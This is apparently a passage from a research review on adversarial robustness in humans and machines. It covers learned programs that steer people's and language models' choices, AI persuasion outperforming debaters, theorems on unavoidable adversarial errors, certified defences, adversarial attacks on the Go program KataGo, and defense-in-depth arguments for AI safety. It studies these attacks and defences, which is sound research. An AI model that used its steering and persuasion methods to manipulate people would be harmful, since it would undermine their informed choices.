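| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target side on average, against a baseline of 50% |
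| Press a key for some shapes but not others | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The partner earned significantly more than one who repaid at random |

In the first task, people made 100 choices between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It began by rewarding the target square. Once someone had settled on that square, it placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. When some people tried the other square once, found nothing, and went back, the program put a reward there immediately after they had left.

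In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for 90% of them. The program controlled only the timing of the other 10%, and it did this without seeing the person's responses. It put more of these rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert. Errors rose by 23%. The analysis included only people with fewer than 32 errors, so the result does not cover the least attentive participants.

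In the investment task, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any amount to the program. The experimenter tripled the money, and the program decided how much to return. One version was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then sharply cut the amount it returned, and gave back nothing in the last round. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that this version earned an average of 273 units from people, out of a possible 600. A second version was designed to make the two players' earnings equal. When 155 new people played with it, the gap in earnings was smaller than under random repayment, so the same method can also steer people towards an outcome that is good for them.

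In the first task, the program steered the surrogate to the target side 76% of the time and people 70% of the time. Transfer attacks usually lose some effectiveness in this way. The surrogate also had to resemble the learner being attacked. Another program, trained against a simple learning algorithm, steered that algorithm to the target side 73% of the time but the surrogate for people only 58% of the time.

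### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker does not always need detailed data. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-designed rule that biased people just as strongly in a public contest with the same limit of 25 rewards per side. The researchers guessed that people like regularity, so their program rewarded the target side at predictable intervals that slowly lengthened, and stopped the pattern whenever someone tried the other side. People chose the target side 69.8% of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the rule beat every other entry, but Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. Both can be right if Technion UK means only schedules fixed in advance, which could not react to a participant's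 choices.

An attacker can use general knowledge of psychology instead of fitting a surrogate model to the target. Con artists may always have worked this way. They have no white-box access to a victim, but they have practised on other people and know which habits most people share.

The attacks cost people a very small amount of money. In the contest, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Participants who preferred the target side had some reason to, because it had paid more often when they chose it. But they were wrong about the other side, because the attacker had hidden its rewards.

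People also differ in how easy they are to steer. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) reanalysed this kind of attack with smaller, more interpretable recurrent networks. Its model of each person's behaviour before the attack predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper classed 36% of people as resistant, and these people had shown almost no preference between the options beforehand. An attacker with records of people's ordinary behaviour could therefore pick out the most susceptible people before starting.

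Zhang's group tried the three-step method on language models that are now several generations old, fitting a surrogate to each. This comparison of people and models is fairer than most because the attackers had the same kind of access to both.

| Target | Chose the target side before the attack | During the attack | Who earned more in the investment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | 70% | Attacker |
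| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | Attacker |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | Model |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | Model |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | Model |

People and GPT-3.5 were harder to steer in the first task than the other three models, which seldom changed sides once they had found a reward. Occasionally trying the other side makes a target less predictable. In the investment task, people and GPT-3.5 were the easiest to exploit because they kept investing after low repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 lost little because they invested little, but this caution also kept their earnings low with the fair partner, with whom people did well. According to Zhang and colleagues, people's willingness to trust helped them with the fair partner but cost them money with the other. When attackers had comparable access to people and models, people were more robust than most of the models in the first task but less robust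 in the investment task.

### A stronger persuader

Attackers can also become stronger without learning anything more about a particular target. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The human persuaders included debate champions and professional fundraisers, but the people being persuaded were online survey participants, so the results show how strong the attacker is, not whether experts can resist it.

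In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Human persuaders in every group except the randomly chosen laypeople could win a top prize of £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

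| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

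The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89). This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the messages.

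In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

Being persuaded is not always a mistake. Someone who learns how a charity uses its money and then gives it 20 pence may have made a better decision than before, and policy positions have no agreed correct answer. By the standard used for fraud, a person has erred only if they would regret the decision on learning the facts. But participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as closely associated with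 persuasion as true ones. A persuader who wanted people to err could therefore use the same method.

### Protection outside the individual mind

A target's freedom to wait and consult others protects people only when they use it. Institutions can require it. If a company lets any clerk pay an invoice alone, an attacker needs to deceive only one. Suppose that a forged invoice deceives each clerk with probability 10%, and the attacker sends it to ten clerks. The chance that at least one pays is 65%. If every payment also needs a second clerk's signature, and the second clerk judges the invoice independently, each attempt succeeds with probability

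$$p\times q=0.1\times 0.1=0.01,$$

where *q* is the chance that the second clerk is deceived when the first has been. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 10%. But if the second clerk signs because the first one did, *q* is close to 1 and the rule achieves almost nothing. Greenspan had this problem, because everyone who recommended the fund to him relied on the same false account.

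Waiting periods give people time to check. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. People with more time can verify the advice and decide more accurately, while people with a tight deadline tend to follow it. People also stop relying on a system after they notice a few errors, which limits the damage from repeated attacks. An attacker can therefore let the system perform well until users stop checking. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, a few well-timed attacks could influence decisions more than frequent ones. Jia Tan similarly did two years of helpful work on XZ Utils to build trust before attacking.

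A delay may also help because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about giving. Someone who had to confirm a decision months later would therefore be much less influenced by the persuader. These figures don't show whether a delay of a day or a week, which is more practical for most payments, would be enough.

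George's group proposes an independent check on companies that control the rewards their users receive. An auditor would fit a small recurrent network to each user's record of choices and look for changes outside the normal range, which could mean someone was steering the user. The check uses the attacker's own method for defence and doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

The persuasion experiment tested limits on the attacker's speed, so their effect has been measured more directly than that of second signatures or waiting periods. Restricting the AI to human-length messages at human speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to just under 10. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. A messaging platform could impose such a limit on automated accounts without requiring any action from the people they message.

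## Whether every capable mind must have errors an attacker could use

A second signature or a waiting period limits the damage from people's errors but doesn't remove the errors, and it may be impossible to remove them all. Several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, any system that makes occasional mistakes must make some on inputs very close to ones it handles correctly. If those assumptions hold widely enough, the same is true of people and of more intelligent minds.

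### The argument from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the most general version. Take a photograph and make many copies, adding random noise to every pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that a person or a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction *p* of the copies, with *p* below one half. Then at least half of the copies lie within an L2 distance of

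$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of a picture that gets a wrong answer. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 1%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −2.33 and the distance is 2.33σ.

In a colour picture with 150,528 values, the random noise has a typical length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ, and causes an error one time in a hundred. A well-chosen change about 170 times smaller than the noise, added to a noisy copy, is enough to cause an error in half of the copies.

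In the simplest case, a system adds up weighted pixel values and errs whenever the total passes a threshold. If the squares of the weights add up to one, the noise changes the total by a random amount with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, because most of the random changes cancel out. An error rate of 1% means the threshold is 2.33σ away. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that raises the total, so none of the changes cancel out.

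A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that this is the best case for the defender. With any other boundary shape and the same number of errors, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to an error. The theorem therefore applies to any fixed decision rule, whether a network, a person or a committee uses it. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that adversarial errors may be inevitable for people, since people sometimes misclassify pictures.

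Higher accuracy increases the distance only slowly:

| Error rate in noise | Half the noisy copies have an error within | Share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 1.5% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million raises the limit only 2.6-fold. A mind far better than people at recognising noisy pictures would still have errors close to most of them, unless it made no errors.

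### Clean pictures and inconsistent viewers

The theorem covers the noisy copies, not the clean photograph. Suppose a viewer errs only on the 1% of copies with the strongest noise. Nearly all the copies are 388σ from the original, give or take about 2σ, so half of them are within about 1.6σ of an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean photograph is almost 390σ from the nearest error. People could likewise have errors near very noisy pictures and none near clear ones.

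Ford and colleagues searched for the network errors nearest to clean photographs, a search nobody can run on a person. They found most of the errors about as close as they would be if the boundary between correct and incorrect answers were flat. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. With a flat boundary, that rate would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

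The theorem also assumes that each picture has one right answer and that the system always responds to it in the same way. The first assumption fails if the noise completely hides the subject, and the second fails for people. Someone might recognise every noisy picture but press the wrong button at random 1% of the time. No particular picture causes these errors, so an attacker can't trigger them by choosing the right picture. Experimenters can estimate how many errors are random by showing people the same noisy pictures twice and counting how often they repeat a mistake. Illusions show that people make some repeatable errors, but not that the pictures causing them are close to noisy photographs.

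An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that such small changes could reliably fool people. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance of 2.33σ is an L2 size of 0.23, and people in the experiment could hardly tell two pictures apart even when they differed by 1. If a change of 0.23 reliably turned a dog into a cat for a viewer, the viewer could tell the pictures apart by that alone. Guo and colleagues tested only changes designed to affect particular neurons, so other changes of the same size might be easier to see. But a faint change near a person's boundary between categories probably just makes a wrong answer slightly more likely, like the biases of a few percentage points that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

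The theorem proves that an error is nearby but doesn't give its direction. Even when a network's parameters are public, finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. But attackers usually don't need the nearest error, and following the gradient often finds one close enough.

### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with an exact right answer for every input. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the system has to identify which sphere the point is on.

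They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving points along the surface of the inner sphere, and found them an average of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that for any system with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

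$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. In so many dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even a patch around a pole that covers only 1% of the surface therefore has to extend nearly to the equator, which puts it close to almost every other point.

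This result is stronger than the noise theorem in one way, because the points close to errors are ordinary inputs. But it assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and real pictures are not. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. A real network erred on 0.7% of the digits, and its errors were only 1.3 away on average. So for digits a low error rate doesn't force errors to be close, and the network could have been much more robust without becoming more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

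Errors were avoidable even on the spheres. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a rule based on a point's distance from the centre is simple and robust. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that added up weighted squares of the coordinates. It learned a perfect rule from 50 million examples. When trained on a set of only one million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 weights were outside the range that a perfect rule allows. The wrong weights cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could choose a point where they didn't.

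In another test, the researchers started this network with a perfect rule, so it had no errors for an attacker to find. They then trained it further in the usual way, by reducing its average loss. This loss also rewards confidence, so it can keep falling when there are no errors left to remove. The further training lowered the average loss but introduced errors that an attacker could find.

### Robust rules that are hard to learn

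A mind might also fail to be robust because it cannot work out the robust rule. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons known classifiers are fragile: no robust rule exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. They cite people as evidence that robust rules for classifying pictures exist. That evidence looks weaker now that altered photographs have changed most viewers' answers, although those viewers may not have been wrong.

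Their main result is that computation can be the obstacle. They constructed a task for which a robust rule exists and an ordinarily accurate rule is easy to learn. A fairly small number of examples is enough to identify the robust rule, but a learner that works from averages over the data, as most known methods do, needs an exponential number of steps to find any robust rule.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example that covers every fast learning method, if a standard cryptographic assumption is true. The task is to distinguish random bit strings from strings generated by a formula. Someone who knows a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number, can do this quickly and robustly, but without the key no fast method does much better than guessing.

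The researchers then add one more number to each string, which reveals the answer. A learner can get nearly everything right by reading that number, but if an attacker changes it, the learner is back to guessing. Jia Tan's record of helpful work on XZ Utils was a similar cue that an attacker could control.

These tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising animals or honest people is equally hard. But if the cryptographic assumption is true, they are counterexamples to the claim that enough intelligence always brings robustness. No mind with a realistic amount of computing time could learn the robust rule from examples, however well it did on ordinary inputs, though it could use the rule if someone gave it the key.

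### Errors that exist but cannot be found

For some kinds of input, attackers are certain to find errors quickly. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves this for inputs made of many independent parts, when the attacker may change only a limited number of them. The number of steps needed grows only moderately with the size of the input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the result to some other cases, including bell-curve noise with a limit on the total size of the changes. These proofs don't cover ordinary pictures or messages, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph strongly depend on each other, as do the words in a letter.

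In other cases, the errors exist but no realistic attacker can find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with a classifier that has errors close to many of its inputs. They attach a short digital signature to each input, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier checks the signature before answering and rejects any input whose signature does not match.

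An attacker who alters the input now needs a matching signature for the altered version. Such a signature exists and is short, so substituting it is a small change, and the errors are about as close to the original input as before. But if the signature scheme is secure, no realistic attacker has enough time to find the right signature without the key. Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always answer and realistic attackers still almost never find an error. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as recognising images.

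People can use digital signatures to verify messages and websites, but not the light that reaches their eyes. The passkeys that Troy Hunt recommends work on this principle. A valid signature proves only that the key holder approved the content, not that they are honest. Jia Tan had the authority to publish new versions of XZ Utils, so checking who had approved the release would not have stopped the backdoor.

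### How many dimensions a concept has

Salvatore and colleagues think that the main cause of adversarial errors is the enormous variety of pictures that a network will accept as examples of a concept, and that the theorems about high dimensions miss this. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a category as all the pictures that the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. To collect samples for "cat", a program starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the network confidently classifies the picture as a cat. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise to a person.

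The researchers then measured how many dimensions each set has. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λⱼ of the samples along each direction *j*:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, *d* is 10. The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. For sets with many dimensions it gives only a lower limit, because an accurate figure would need an impractical number of samples.

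CIFAR-10 pictures consist of 3,072 values. These are the approximate results for a single category:

| Set of pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 10 | 20 |
| Ordinary network's set | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Sets of the most robust networks | 250 | 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues mainly compare about 20 dimensions for human concepts with 3,060 for a network's, but the two figures come from different measures. Each measure on its own still shows a very large gap, with 10 dimensions for human concepts and 3,060 for the network's on one, and 20 and at least 500 on the other.

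A set that extends in almost every direction can come close to every picture, so a small change to a photograph of a dog may move it into the "cat" set. To illustrate this, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as an ellipsoid at a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rose towards 3,072, the average squared distance between it and a random picture fell from about 500 to about 50.

They tested the idea on 18 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to more than 70%. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and sets with fewer dimensions were farther from random starting pictures. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional sets looked like horses, dogs or deer. A smaller test on ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

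These results are correlations, so adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness without either one causing the other. The sampling method may also create part of the pattern, because the program starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so the measured dimension will be high. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily the network's answer changes, which it is supposed to explain.

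A set can also have many dimensions and still be small. A tiny ball in a 3,072-dimensional space has all 3,072 dimensions, but it is far from almost every point in that space. The ellipsoid model produced short distances because Salvatore and colleagues gave the ellipsoid about the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's set.

### A search compared with a photo collection

The comparison with people has a more serious problem. A search found the network's set, but nobody can run that search on a person, so ordinary photographs represent the human set. If the researchers had represented the network's concept of a cat by the cat photographs it labels correctly, they would have measured about 20 dimensions for the network too.

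The figure of 20 dimensions describes natural photographs of cats, but people also recognise cats in drawings, toys and blurred pictures. They still see a cat if a program changes every value in a clear photograph by at most one level out of 255, in any combination. So, strictly speaking, the set of images that people accept as cats also has 3,072 dimensions, though it may be very thin in most of them.

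An ordinary network will still confidently call a picture a cat when a person sees only noise. Salvatore and colleagues also found this in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The set of pictures it matched with a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set it matched with "a photo of a bedroom". The set of pictures that people would place in a given category is therefore probably much smaller than a network's, though how much smaller is unknown. Researchers could estimate this better by generating pictures from noise with an adversarially trained network as a guide and keeping those that people confidently recognise. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did something close to the first step in their tests that started from random noise.

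It would not contradict the noise theorem if people misread only a small set of pictures. As long as they consistently misread some noisy pictures, most noisy pictures lie near one they misread. But a smaller set of errors can be farther from clean photographs, which the theorem does not cover and which matter more to an attacker.

### Guarantees within a budget

Engineers can prove that some classifiers have no errors within a stated budget. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Suppose that the network computes a score *f*(*x*), and that a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". If a change to the picture can never alter the score by more than *K* times the change's L2 size, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

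$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

With a score of 0.5 and *K* = 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. The proof holds against every attacker, even one with white-box access and unlimited computing time.

Keeping *K* small is difficult. Researchers usually calculate it by multiplying the limits for the separate layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, *K* is 1,024 and the guarantee for the same score shrinks to about 0.0005. Hu and colleagues therefore build their networks mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. They have trained such networks with one to two billion parameters.

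Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen's group proved that if 99% of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, no change to the picture smaller than 2.33σ can alter the result. The noise theorem gives the same distance, but here the nearest picture that gets a different answer must be at least that far from the original. The system can only estimate the 99% from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), the sample typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of copies. The same paper reports that most methods for formally verifying an existing network work only on networks much smaller than those in practical use.

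The guaranteed budgets are small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier methods on CIFAR-10 pictures, with the budget limiting the sum of all changes to a picture. The strongest of three methods guaranteed a correct answer for 69.8% of pictures at a budget of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a budget of 3. Turning a single pixel from black to white uses up a budget of 3, because each of its three colour values changes by 1. Garg and colleagues point out that changes beyond the guaranteed budget can still fool a classifier while the picture looks the same to a person.

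### Tasks with exact rules

Some programs are robust even when an attacker can submit any input. A proof checker reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. If the rules are consistent and the checker applies them correctly, it will never accept a proof of a contradiction, no matter what file an attacker sends.

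A proof checker is robust even though it must respond to small changes of the kind an image classifier should ignore. One altered symbol can make a proof invalid, and the checker then has to reject it. It can always give the right answer because the rules define exactly what a valid proof is, whereas no one has written such a definition of a cat or an honest business partner.

Engineers can apply the same approach to other software by writing an exact specification and proving that the program meets it for every input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein's group did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. Their proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and an attacker can still use anything the specification leaves out.

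A person who uses a proof checker doesn't have to trust the author of a proof, however persuasive the author is. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. A dishonest author could prove a trivial statement that sounds like an important result, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

### Declining to answer

A system that must answer either "cat" or "dog" divides all possible pictures into two groups, and a tiny change to a picture at the border can change the answer. If the system may also answer "unclear", it can leave a gap between the two groups. If that gap is wider than the largest change an attacker is allowed to make, the attacker cannot turn a correct "cat" into a wrong "dog".

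The attacker may still be able to make the system decline. The noise theorem applies to refusals as well as errors, so if a system declines on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of a refusal. Abstaining replaces some wrong answers with delays and extra work, which is usually a good trade for a clerk with a suspicious invoice.

Knowing when to abstain is hard. On the two spheres, the errors the search found were ordinary points on the sphere, with no sign of tampering. The network was also confident about some of its worst errors, so abstaining whenever confidence was low would have missed them. A signature can reveal tampering that the input itself does not, but only if someone signed the original.

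Some tasks don't allow abstaining or taking time to check. Garg and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier, which must give an answer even if the picture looks suspicious. People usually have more time, and a con artist who sets a deadline is trying to take that time away.

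## What people infer from human fallibility about artificial minds

Researchers draw conflicting lessons for AI from the evidence on how easily people are fooled. Some argue that if attackers can fool even a brain, engineers should build systems that stay secure when one part fails. Others say that people live well enough without worst-case robustness, so an AI could too. A third group takes people's resistance to faint perturbations as a sign that machines could be much more robust than they are. The most pessimistic argument is that human approval of an AI system means little if the system can fool its supervisors.

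All four depend on how closely skill and robustness go together. The board game Go is a good test case, because Go programs play far better than any person and researchers have attacked them thoroughly.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead.

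Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy and could get the KataGo network's output for any position, but could not see the network's parameters. The first attacker beat KataGo's network by getting it to end the game too early, and a simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training.

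The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

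The attacker loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explanation of this work for non-specialists, disputes the word "superhuman" because strong human players can beat these programs. The disagreement is mostly about whether the word describes average or worst-case performance. KataGo is superhuman on average, against opponents who try to play good Go, but not in the worst case.

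### Attempts to repair the programs

Robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go, because the attacker can only make legal moves and a program that plays against itself faces an opponent in every game. An idealised form of this training leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself, which presumably had the same blind spot and so was unlikely to find the trick.

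In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added training games that started from positions with rings, so the researchers attacked the newer versions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they built a Go program with a transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. In the table, each program searches 65,536 positions per move and faces an attacker trained specifically against it.

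| Defence | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three attackers used versions of the ring that differ in its size and the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but KataGo could learn to defend against one version and still lose to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a trick without a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The trick won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

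The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker, trained after the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist an attack that stays the same also took little computing. Finding attacks took 18 times as much over the nine rounds, so a faster way to find them might help the defender most. The researchers also suggest training against a varied set of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

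### What Go can and cannot show about people

KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games of Go but handles rings of stones much worse than an amateur does, so its skill did not make it robust. Skill and robustness are still related, because more search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit.

Even beginners can learn to defend against the ring, but the ring is an attack on KataGo, so this doesn't show that people lack similar flaws. Nobody can practise against a frozen copy of a professional player, as they can with KataGo, so nobody knows whether some strange and otherwise weak strategy would beat a particular champion.

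Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their program did. Centuries of play between people might likewise not expose every flaw in how people play. Once the program had found the trick, however, a person could learn it from game records.

After losing a few games to the same odd strategy, a human champion would study it and change their play, whereas the attacked KataGo could not adapt because its network was fixed. A fairer experiment could use the method of Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan to train the attacker against a network fitted to one player's recorded games.

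### Building secure systems from fallible parts

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if adversarial attacks work on the brain, researchers should build secure systems from fragile models. This assumes that a weakness evolution left in the brain is hard to remove from a machine, and that engineers can arrange fallible parts so that their errors do little harm.

The experiments support the starting point, at least for brief glimpses, and the cases of fraud support a broader version of it. They give little support to the premise about evolution. No predator computed changes to individual points of light, so our ancestors faced no selection pressure to resist them. The brain's failure to resist such changes is therefore poor evidence that resistance is difficult. Deception by other people is a better test, since people have had a long time to evolve defences against it and still fall for it.

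But the failures of neural networks are enough to support the recommendation, with little need for evidence about people. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, draws a similar conclusion from attacks on machines, including the one on KataGo. It favours methods of keeping AI on its intended goals that still work when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for "defense in depth", or the Swiss cheese approach, which uses several imperfect layers of protection in the hope that their holes do not line up.

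Extra layers of checking help only if their errors are largely independent, as with two clerks who must both sign for a payment. Three identical copies of one model would all accept the same forged invoices.

Human institutions have some variety by default, because no two people have quite the same weaknesses. AI developers have to create it, and in Go, using different programs was not enough. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without practising against either. People who understood the trick adapted it to beat several more programs. An amateur who watched for rings would probably protect KataGo better than a second strong program would, despite being far worse at Go. The most reliable layers of defence may be those that do not rely on judgement, such as Troy Hunt's password manager, but only if people cannot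 easily override them.

### Whether a safe AI needs worst-case robustness

In online discussions of AI safety, some participants argue that human values do not depend on worst-case robustness. Some book or speech might persuade almost anyone to act against their values, but people mostly keep their values because they don't go looking for it. Someone who knows that a book was written to convince them by any means has a reason to distrust their reaction to it, or not to read it. On this view, an AI that understood its weaknesses could likewise avoid situations that might corrupt it, so it could be safe without withstanding every possible input.

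Critics reply that a powerful AI's own planning may exploit its errors without any outside attacker. Suppose the AI scores possible plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, and one plan in a million is harmful but gets an enormous score by mistake. If the AI considers a hundred plans, it has a one in ten thousand chance of finding such a plan. If it considers ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it, so better planning makes the result worse.

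Defenders of the argument answer that a sensible agent would not plan this way. People start from methods that have worked before, rather than scoring every imaginable plan, and are suspicious of a plan that looks too good. The FAR.AI essay describes a training proposal with a similar feature, in which a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that are likely to make the copies fail. But it also has detailed information about its own weaknesses, and a single corrupted answer could spread through the rest of the reasoning.

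Ordinary life supports the premise that people can function despite exploitable errors. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep their values under a determined attack, because most people never face one. Some who do face one succumb, such as the cult members cited in the FAR.AI essay, who have lost their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives.

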